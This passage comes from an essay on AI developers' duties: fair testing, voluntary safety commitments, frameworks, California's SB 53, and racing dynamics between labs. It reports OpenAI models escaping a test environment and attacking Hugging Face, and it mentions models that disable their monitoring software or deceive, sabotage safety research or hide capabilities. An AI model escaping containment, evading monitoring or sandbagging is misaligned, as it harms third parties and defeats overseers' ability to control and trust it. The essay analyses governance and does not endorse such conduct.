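*Companies should not gain an advantage over rivals by shifting burdens onto others.* This norm follows closely from Heath's approach. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and want the same hospital contract. One tests for thirty days, while the other tests for three and signs the contract first. If the faster company ran equally good tests with better tools, it won fairly. If it left out important tests, it got its head start by exposing the public to more risk. The slower company also has a complaint, because it lost the contract by running tests that its rival skipped.

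*Each developer should carry a fair share of common safety work.* This work includes designing tests that other companies can use, warning them about faults their models probably share, and studying failures that nobody yet understands. Rawls, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, held that people who willingly accept the benefits of a fair cooperative scheme should do their part in it. Rawls was mainly interested in political institutions, so applying his principle to AI developers extends it.

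The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that giving someone a benefit they didn't ask for doesn't put them in your debt. If neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, a resident who sometimes enjoys it doesn't owe them a day of broadcasting. This is a good reason not to demand a contribution from a small company for safety research it never used, but a poor defence for a developer that built its test programme from methods its rivals published. For that developer, three days of testing might be long enough to find any serious fault, because other companies spent months working out what to look for. It would then have met the safety norm, but if it never published or contributed anything in return, it would still be taking more than its share.

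### Williams's publicity objection

Andrew Williams (1998) defended Rawls against Cohen in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity*. Williams thought principles of justice apply to institutions because institutions consist of public rules, not merely because of their effects. A rule is public only if people can know whom it applies to, what it requires and how far others comply. A tax code can pass this test, since taxpayers can look up the rates and auditors can inspect the accounts.

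Compliance with Cohen's norm about salaries is much harder to check. He allowed people some freedom to pursue their own interests, so a surgeon may keep some extra pay, and more if her work is unusually unpleasant. Nobody else can tell how unpleasant she finds it or whether she has asked for more than her due. Williams concluded that such a norm can't be a principle of justice.

A norm that developers should "test as much as fairness requires" has the same problem. Outsiders can't tell which models it covers or how many days of testing would satisfy it, and a developer that tries hard to comply can't prove this to its rivals. Each company may suspect the others of cheating and begin to cut its own tests.

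Cohen (2008) replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* that some norms of justice are vague and hard to check. In wartime Britain, people thought that everyone ought to do their bit, although nobody could calculate exactly how much each person owed. An even clearer case is a landlord who turns away a tenant because of her race. He acts unjustly even if nobody could ever prove his reason. Difficulty in checking is still a good reason to be cautious about accusing or punishing people.

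Williams's objection is also about principles of justice, and the duty not to injure people doesn't depend on whether anyone can check that it is followed. A factory that secretly poisons a river wrongs the people downstream even if they never find out. So if Williams was right, his objection would weaken the fairness norms more than the safety norms.

Companies are also easier to check than surgeons. A developer keeps records of when its tests began and ended, how much computing power they used and which faults remained unexplained. An outside evaluator could read those records, but nobody records how a surgeon privately weighs her own interests against other people's. A developer's records can still mislead, because a company could spend thirty days on easy tests. Norms can be more precise for some choices than for others, and testing before release raises different problems from training.

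Andrew Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, defends part of Williams's side. He argues that some duties of justice depend on reciprocity, so a person has them only if others do their part. It would then matter a great deal whether people can see what others are doing. But Lister holds that not all duties depend on reciprocity, because some are also owed to third parties. A developer might therefore owe less to rivals that refuse to share safety work, but just as much to the patients its model could harm. Whether it must hold back when its rivals don't is a separate dispute.

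### When may a developer stop testing?

More testing might always find another problem, so a developer required to prevent every serious harm could never release anything. Critics of Cohen similarly object that a person who judged every private decision by its effect on the worst-off would have little time for anything else. Cohen meant his allowance for self-interest to prevent this. A company has no private life to protect, but its employees and owners do, and it needs income to pay for later safety work.

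A better reason to stop testing is that delay harms people too. If a model helps doctors find tumours earlier, waiting another month for it harms some patients. The norms therefore require the developer to compare harms, including harms to people outside the company. The developer may stop when another week of testing would prevent less expected harm than the delay would cause, but it may not count its own lost revenue as a loss to the public.

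Saunders sets a higher bar for decisions that risk disaster. He wants overwhelming evidence of net benefit before a company imposes a significant risk on others. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't be enough, but ten times might be, if the company was confident that its estimates weren't off by a factor of ten. He wants this margin because errors are likely and some are unrecoverable. The same rule would be excessive for a low-stakes model, such as one that could do nothing worse than give people the wrong train times.

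### Disagreement about acceptable risk

Saunders thinks a one in a thousand chance of worldwide catastrophe is probably too high. Someone whose child has an incurable disease might accept that risk for the sake of faster medical research, and someone else might accept no such risk. Developers could argue that no norm applies when reasonable people disagree this much.

But a developer that releases after three days has also acted on its own view of acceptable risk, and it stands to gain more from an early release than almost anyone else. Disagreement about acceptable risk is a reason to involve other people in the decision. Gabriel's requirement of public justification also supports involving them, since the reasons for a decision must be ones that people could accept from a common point of view despite their differences.

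Saunders saw this problem inside OpenAI when the company was writing its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. By his account, the initial draft didn't say whether the company would release a model that it rated a "Critical" risk, the most severe level. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release models rated "High" or "Critical" unless it could reduce the risk. The chief executive still made the final decision and could overrule the internal advisory group. Saunders later resigned over the company's leadership, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his story shows how much a safety commitment can depend on who takes part in the discussion.

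The disagreement also has limits. Hardly anyone would defend releasing a powerful model that sometimes disables its monitoring software if the company hadn't tried to find out why. Saunders argues that developers who understand a fault deeply may be able to prevent similar ones, while developers who have only patched the behaviour they saw don't know how many similar faults remain. He considers such a patch unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic. A developer may have to use its judgement where informed people disagree, but that doesn't entitle it to choose a risk that almost nobody would accept.

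### Which choices the norms cover

Cohen, Heath and Gabriel don't provide a test for sorting a developer's choices, but four questions follow from their arguments and the replies to their critics:

- **How large could the effect be?** Cohen's argument makes this central. The answer should take account of how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be.
- **Who bears the risk?** Heath's approach gives a company wide freedom to gamble with its owners' money, and much less freedom to endanger outsiders or customers who can't judge the danger.
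- **What does the developer know?** This should include what it could find out at reasonable cost. Otherwise a company could reduce its duties by testing less and remaining ignorant.
- **Can the developer undo the choice?** Gabriel points out that designers have opportunities to prevent unfairness that may not arise later. The same is true of a fault that a developer could fix before release but not afterwards.

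The norms cover a choice if it could seriously harm people and much of the danger falls on those who haven't knowingly accepted it. What the developer knows and whether it can reverse the choice then affect how much care it owes. This test applies to individual decisions, so it doesn't determine what a company owes to shared safety work, which depends on its conduct over several years.

The colour of an app icon is an easy example of a choice that safety and fairness norms don't normally cover. A blue icon might attract more customers than a green one, and a rival might lose a lot of money. But the rival loses because customers preferred another product, which is how competition is supposed to work. The colour endangers nobody, and the company can change it the next day. The norms would apply only in an unusual case, such as a company copying a bank's icon to get people to enter their account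 details.

Safety norms apply to some decisions about release dates. If a developer has finished its tests and moves the launch from Tuesday to Thursday to avoid a public holiday, the norms don't apply. They do apply if it moves the launch forward before its staff have finished testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, because the danger falls largely on people who will never hear about the decision. The developer also knows which tests are missing, and its customers probably don't. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw access within hours, although it can't recover records that attackers have already stolen. It needs stronger evidence before release if it publishes the weights, because it can't withdraw the copies.

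A red-team budget affects which faults the developer will find, even though it looks like ordinary spending. For a frontier model, most of the people exposed to the missed faults may be outsiders, and often only the developer knows what the budget left out. The developer can add money until release, after which users and attackers will find some of the faults instead. The norms therefore cover the budget, though they would hardly apply to the budget for a small model that sorts holiday photographs.

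To judge a cut to a developer's safety testing budget, an outsider would need to know which tests the developer dropped and what its staff had said about them. The total alone doesn't show whether the developer has spent enough. Cutting the budget from $2 million to $1 million could be harmless if the cancelled tests repeated earlier ones, but reckless if they were the only tests for a dangerous ability that the developer's own researchers expected to find.

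## The view that developers are bound by what they have promised

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a test that a developer cancelled was useful or redundant, but they can more easily tell whether the developer did what it announced. If the developer in the opening example had published a policy of testing every new model for thirty days, anyone could fault its three-day test without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Some people think this is the only fair way to criticise a lawful choice. In their view, when the law leaves a choice open, a developer is bound if it publicly commits to one option and other people rely on that commitment.

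### Why a promise would bind

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained promises by the assurance they give. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something, knowing that the other wants to be sure of it, and both understand this. He must then do it unless the other person releases him or he has some special justification. A developer gives a hospital this kind of assurance if it promises thirty days of testing and the hospital then connects the model to its patient records. The developer can't cancel the promise by deciding later that the last 27 days cost too much.

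Scanlon also described a weaker duty for people who create an expectation without promising anything. They must take reasonable steps to protect anyone who would lose by relying on it, and a timely warning is often enough. A company that says it "intends" to test a model for thirty days hasn't guaranteed that it will. But if it knows that the hospital is counting on thirty days of testing, it should warn the hospital before releasing the model after only three days.

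The view has more trouble explaining what a developer owes to people who never deal with it. A patient whose records hackers steal has probably never read a safety policy, so she didn't rely on one. A defender could answer that others relied on the developer's promise on her behalf. The hospital chose the model because of the promise, and legislators may have put off a law on testing because companies had promised to test.

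On this view, a developer that promises nothing owes nobody a test of any particular length. It can release a model after three days of testing without breaking its word, while a rival that promised thirty days and stopped after twenty has done wrong, even though the rival's model is probably safer. That result makes sense if breaking a promise is a different wrong from endangering people, but it is implausible if promises are the only source of duties, because a company could then avoid every duty by promising nothing. Rawls's remark that people have a duty not to be cruel whether or not they have promised also applies here.

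### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They committed to "internal and external red-teaming" of their models and to public reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already on the market. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity but gave no figure for that or for testing, and they did not promise to halt anything. They wrote that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so it is reasonable to think that the government was relying on the commitments in the meantime.

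Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, they would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a firm duty to stop, although each company sets the threshold that triggers it. The companies also promised to assess risks before release, but to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". They promised to assign "sufficient" resources, which a developer that spent $1 million on testing and another that spent $100 million could both say they had done.

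By late 2024, the companies said they had kept their promises. All the White House signatories except Inflection gave details of their progress to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, and all seven said they tested models internally and externally. These were the companies' own accounts, and none mentioned an audit. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that her time at OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

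### The wording of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks contain the most detailed promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and nine covered when or how often to test. The paper's nine common elements don't include a budget, a number of staff or a share of computing power for safety work.

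Some of the commitments METR quotes would be easy to break, and others would be nearly impossible to break. The table shows the wording when METR quoted it, and several companies have revised their policies since.

| Company | Operative words | What the words require | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "we will stop development" | Stopping work on a model that reaches the critical risk threshold, if Meta can't mitigate the risk | Whether the model has reached the threshold, and whether mitigation is possible |
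| OpenAI | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until…" | Holding a model back until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk | What is sufficient |
| Magic | "We commit to developing detailed dangerous capability evaluations" | Having the tests ready before releasing a frontier coding model | How demanding the tests are |
| Amazon | "will apply appropriate safeguards" | Adding some safeguard once a model crosses a critical threshold | Which safeguards are appropriate |
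| xAI | "may utilize" | Nothing | Whether to use the thresholds and procedures it describes |

A promise needs both a firm verb and a specific action to create a firm duty. Amazon and Meta both say "will", but the word "appropriate" in Amazon's promise lets Amazon decide what it has to do. Meta has promised a specific action, so an outsider who learned that a model had reached the critical threshold without adequate mitigation would know what Meta had to do next. xAI says "may", so it hasn't promised anything, though under Scanlon's weaker duty it should still warn customers it knows are counting on those procedures.

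A developer may also have an honest reason for wording a commitment vaguely. Microsoft explained that it used qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A company that doesn't yet know which tests will matter next year shouldn't promise to run a particular one. But it could promise to publish the tests it chose and its reasons, so that customers could judge whether the choice was appropriate.

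### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made a prominent promise about resources that included a number. It announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under human control, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years.

Less than a year later, both leaders of the team resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

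According to Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would receive the pledged compute in equal amounts each year or mostly in the fourth year. A company can't strictly break a four-year promise in its first year, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The pledge was also for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was promised 20 units in total, which would be only 2% of OpenAI's supply if it later grew to 1,000 units.

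In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as devoting at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told US senators that it had never meant the commitment for one team alone. This version may involve more computing power, because it isn't tied to what the company had in 2023. It also covers more kinds of work, so OpenAI could count the computing power it uses to filter harmful requests to ChatGPT, even though such filtering does little to solve the problem the superalignment team was set up to study.

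OpenAI's original announcement tied the 20% to superalignment, and researchers deciding whether to join the team had good reason to read it that way. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI at least failed in its weaker duty to correct an expectation it had created. Whether it also broke the promise depends on what it delivers by July 2027, and outsiders can't check that without records of how it used its computing power. A promise of 5% a year for a named purpose, with an annual public account, would have been much easier to enforce.

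### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google was about timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, without having published a model card (Google's name for a system card). Critics pointed to the commitments Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said an experimental release was a way to gather feedback and improve the model before then.

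Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Critics said it contained little safety information. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described a wider worry among civil society groups that Google's new way of releasing models itself broke its commitments.

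Google could defend itself by pointing to the text of the White House commitments, which set no deadline for the reports. But the people who receive a promise also have a say in what it means. Miller quotes Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, describing the promise in September 2024. Buchanan said that when companies publish a major new system, they publish a model card or transparency report "with that system", and that they had lived up to this. Google therefore had reason to know that officials expected the report at release, and it could have corrected them.

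Calling the model "experimental" would be a good defence if Google had given it to a few hundred testers, since the final report would depend on what they found. The defence is much weaker for a model open to the public. People who use a free app, and anyone they might harm, face the same risks whether or not the model is labelled "experimental".

California has since settled most of this question for large developers. SB 53 requires them to publish a transparency report no later than a model's release, except when outsiders get access mainly for evaluation. A company in Google's position might argue that gathering feedback is evaluation, but it would struggle to show that gathering feedback was the main purpose of a public app.

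### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

SB 53 lets a large developer choose most of the content of its framework. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the developer's promises then become enforceable in four steps:

1. The developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has published. Each promise in it thereby becomes a legal duty for that company, though not for its rivals.
2. The transparency report for each new model must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil the framework. Outsiders can compare this report with the original promise.
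3. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
4. If the state Attorney General believes that the developer has broken any of these duties, he can sue.

The good-faith exception covers only a company's statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have complied, but the exception wouldn't excuse the failure to comply.

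The penalties are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California legislative analysis. If skipping 27 days of tests saved a developer $20 million, a single maximum penalty would still leave it $19 million ahead. A finding that it had broken its own safety rules could cost it more in lost customers.

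A developer can reduce its risk of being in breach by promising less. It could replace "thirty days" with "as long as we consider appropriate" and would then be in breach only if it ignored its own judgement. The statute allows this. The developer must publish a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. The statute also leaves unclear which version binds the developer between adopting a change and publishing it. A developer could try to use that gap to shorten a test, release the model and announce the new policy three weeks later.

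Enforcement therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove the most useful sentences from a framework. The duty to cover ten matters limits how much they can remove, and customers or investors may ask why a number was taken out. New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" may also make empty wording riskier from January 2027. But none of this requires a developer to be as specific as its most careful competitor.

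### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

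OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

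The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation may be the intended one, but one weakness is that the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway, as a precaution. OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on indirect tests to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary.

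The other weakness is that OpenAI wrote the rule. A company can fairly complain of a vague statute because it had no chance to make it clearer, but OpenAI could have clarified this sentence at any time. For the same reason, courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A court might still hesitate to impose a penalty under an ambiguous text, and no court has ruled on how to read a framework under SB 53.

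California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not publicly accused OpenAI of a violation over this release. His office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November it sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Within days, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a model involved appeared to have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI had promised to put safeguards in place before continuing development.

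The lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's promises. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and that no court has ruled on the allegations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

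The unfair competition claim treats a broken assurance as deception, so the state can use it to enforce promises that a company made outside its framework, such as in a blog post or an interview. A company can avoid this liability, too, by making fewer assurances. The nuisance claim instead depends on the danger to the public, regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

### Promises that their maker can rewrite

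All twelve frameworks that METR compared include provisions for revision. This is a problem for the view that promises bind developers. If a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, it may seem to have promised nothing, just as a person who says "I'll do it unless I change my mind" has given nobody any assurance.

A developer has usually promised only to follow the current version of its safety policy until it announces a new one. A shop can change its returns policy for future customers but not for a coat that someone bought yesterday. Similarly, a developer could give public notice that it will test its next model for ten days instead of thirty. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. But if the first ten days of a thirty-day test go badly, the developer shouldn't end the test early, since the point of the promise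 was that it would hold when the results were inconvenient.

Developers do need to revise their frameworks. A company that promised in 2023 to run a particular test might find by 2026 that every model passes it, dangerous or not. Continuing to run it would keep the promise but waste time that staff could spend on a better test. If the company gave advance notice and explained its reasons publicly, it could replace the test while giving customers time to object or leave.

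A promise is more secure when its maker needs someone else's consent to change it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety (Politico reporting, summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI can't change such an agreement alone. Most voluntary commitments have no counterparty whose consent is required. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including American regulation of medical devices and international nuclear inspections, and judged them to have the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

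Even a promise that nobody can rewrite doesn't explain why a developer should have made it. Suppose a developer gives every customer a year's notice that it will cut its tests from thirty days to three, and then does so. It has kept its word, and a hospital among its customers has had time to find another supplier. But if the shorter test misses a fault that helps hackers break into other hospitals, patients at those hospitals are no better off than if the developer had broken its promise.

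## The view that restraint is owed only when rivals restrain too

A developer that openly cuts its tests to three days may still believe that everyone would be better off if all developers tested for thirty. But a rival may be set to release after three days regardless of what the developer does. If the developer waits, hospitals will buy the rival's model, and hackers looking for a poorly tested model will use that one. The developer will lose its place in the market without making patients any safer. Some people conclude that a developer owes restraint only when its rivals restrain themselves too. They object to *unilateral restraint*, which means accepting a delay or other disadvantage for safety without assurance that rivals will do the same.

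The argument holds only if a developer that holds back alone loses a lot and protects nobody. Whether the loss is large depends partly on what a company gains by rushing.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and each must choose between careful and rushed testing. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and include profit and anything else the companies care about.

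| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by being careful. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the label used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

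Now suppose that rushing alone pays only 2, perhaps because hospitals avoid a model that nobody has tested properly.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. A still prefers to rush if B rushes, but prefers to be careful if B is. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* to A on average and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so being careful is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both rather be careful may still rush because each fears the other will.

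In an assurance game, each company needs assurance that the other will be careful. If A publishes its test plan and an outsider confirms that the tests are under way, B has reason to be careful too, and neither gains by rushing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information wouldn't help, because A would gain by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful. The companies would need enforcement, such as a penalty for rushing. A penalty of more than 1 unit would make care the better choice whatever the other company did. If a regulator caught only half of the companies that rushed, the penalty would have to be more than 2 units.

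People who disagree about regulation often disagree about which of these games developers are playing. When Zuckerberg said that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, he was in effect claiming that a developer gains little by rushing while its rivals hold back.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can skimp on precautions to finish first. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own precautions, extra teams and extra enmity between teams can both increase the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in winning the race.

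A developer that dislikes its rival may accept a greater risk of disaster to finish first. Suppose it can let the rival finish first, with precautions that give a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or overtake by cutting its own precautions, which lowers that chance to 70%. It values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If it values the rival's safe success at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.81 and overtaking 0.70, so it waits. If it dislikes the rival enough to value that success at only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45, so it overtakes and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 30%.

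*Racing to the precipice* reports that, surprisingly, the risk in its model also rises as teams learn more about each other. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much caution it must give up to catch up. This result concerns knowledge of other teams' capabilities, whereas an assurance game calls for knowledge of their precautions, so it does not clearly count against openness about precautions. A developer can describe how it tests its models without announcing how close it is to the next one. However, information about precautions is hard to separate completely from information about capabilities, because many safety tests measure what a model can do.

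Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in the payoff tables:

- **High trust:** each developer thinks the others will probably be careful, so *p* is high.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a developer that is careful alone doesn't lose much.
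- **Low advantage:** a developer that rushes alone doesn't gain much. Cutting this gain from 4 to 2 turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.
- **Shared downside:** both lose heavily if both rush.

Some of these conditions depend on beliefs that may be wrong. Askell and her colleagues wanted to correct the beliefs that companies can safely ignore risks and that only their relative position matters, along with exaggerated views of how much their interests conflict. If a race is based on such mistakes, correcting them could slow it without any change in the law.

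The last condition is also a problem for developers that warn of catastrophe. Suppose that if both companies rushed, their models would probably cause a disaster, and that this lowered each company's payoff from 1 to −1. A company whose rival was rushing would then do better to be careful and get 0, even in the prisoner's dilemma. This assumes that its care would help prevent the disaster, because it gains nothing from being careful if the rival's model would cause the disaster anyway.

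### Anthropic's old and new promises

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework around this argument in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company to monitoring a model's abilities during pretraining. It said that if they matched those of a model that needed a stricter security standard than Anthropic had met, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that standard.

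That promise had an exception, set out in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, makes competitors a central consideration, whereas they had previously been discussed in a footnote. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes three situations in which rivals' conduct or progress affects what Anthropic will do.

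| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
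| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The appendix contains no commitment to delay if several companies are close to building such a model and one of them is careless. Restraint would hurt Anthropic most in this kind of race, but the public may also need it most then.

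Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

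Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

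The last reason, that nobody can yet protect a model from foreign spies, is by itself a reason to wait before building one. To justify going ahead, Anthropic also needs to claim that a less careful company would build one anyway and that the world would be worse off if Anthropic stopped.

The new policy does require Anthropic to explain itself when it relies on that claim. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals' systems pose the risk anyway, it must publish a report on what it knows about the rivals' safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy. Anthropic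 has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.4, of July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI took a different approach in its 2025 framework by keeping its safeguards as the default and adding an exception. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if:

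- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Critics objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The framework remained in use, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach.

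The clause requires OpenAI to show that a rival has been careless before relaxing any of its safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, by contrast, applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. This difference could decide what happens in most cases, because companies rarely know much about each other's safeguards. When the evidence is uncertain, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic's promise doesn't take effect.

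The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer stops companies from sinking to the level of a careless rival, but it still lets them weaken their safeguards in response to one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 if it judged the added risk small, and so could several other companies with the same clause. Each might be right that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a lot.

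### From employees' letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta tried to change the race between developers by asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, did not ask developers to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

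The Hugging Face attack had already made some executives more receptive to restraint. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so society had time to prepare for new capabilities, Axios reported.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors faster than safety research could keep up, and that the attack showed existing safeguards to be inadequate. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements*, he proposed three steps:

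1. Each developer would admit independent evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
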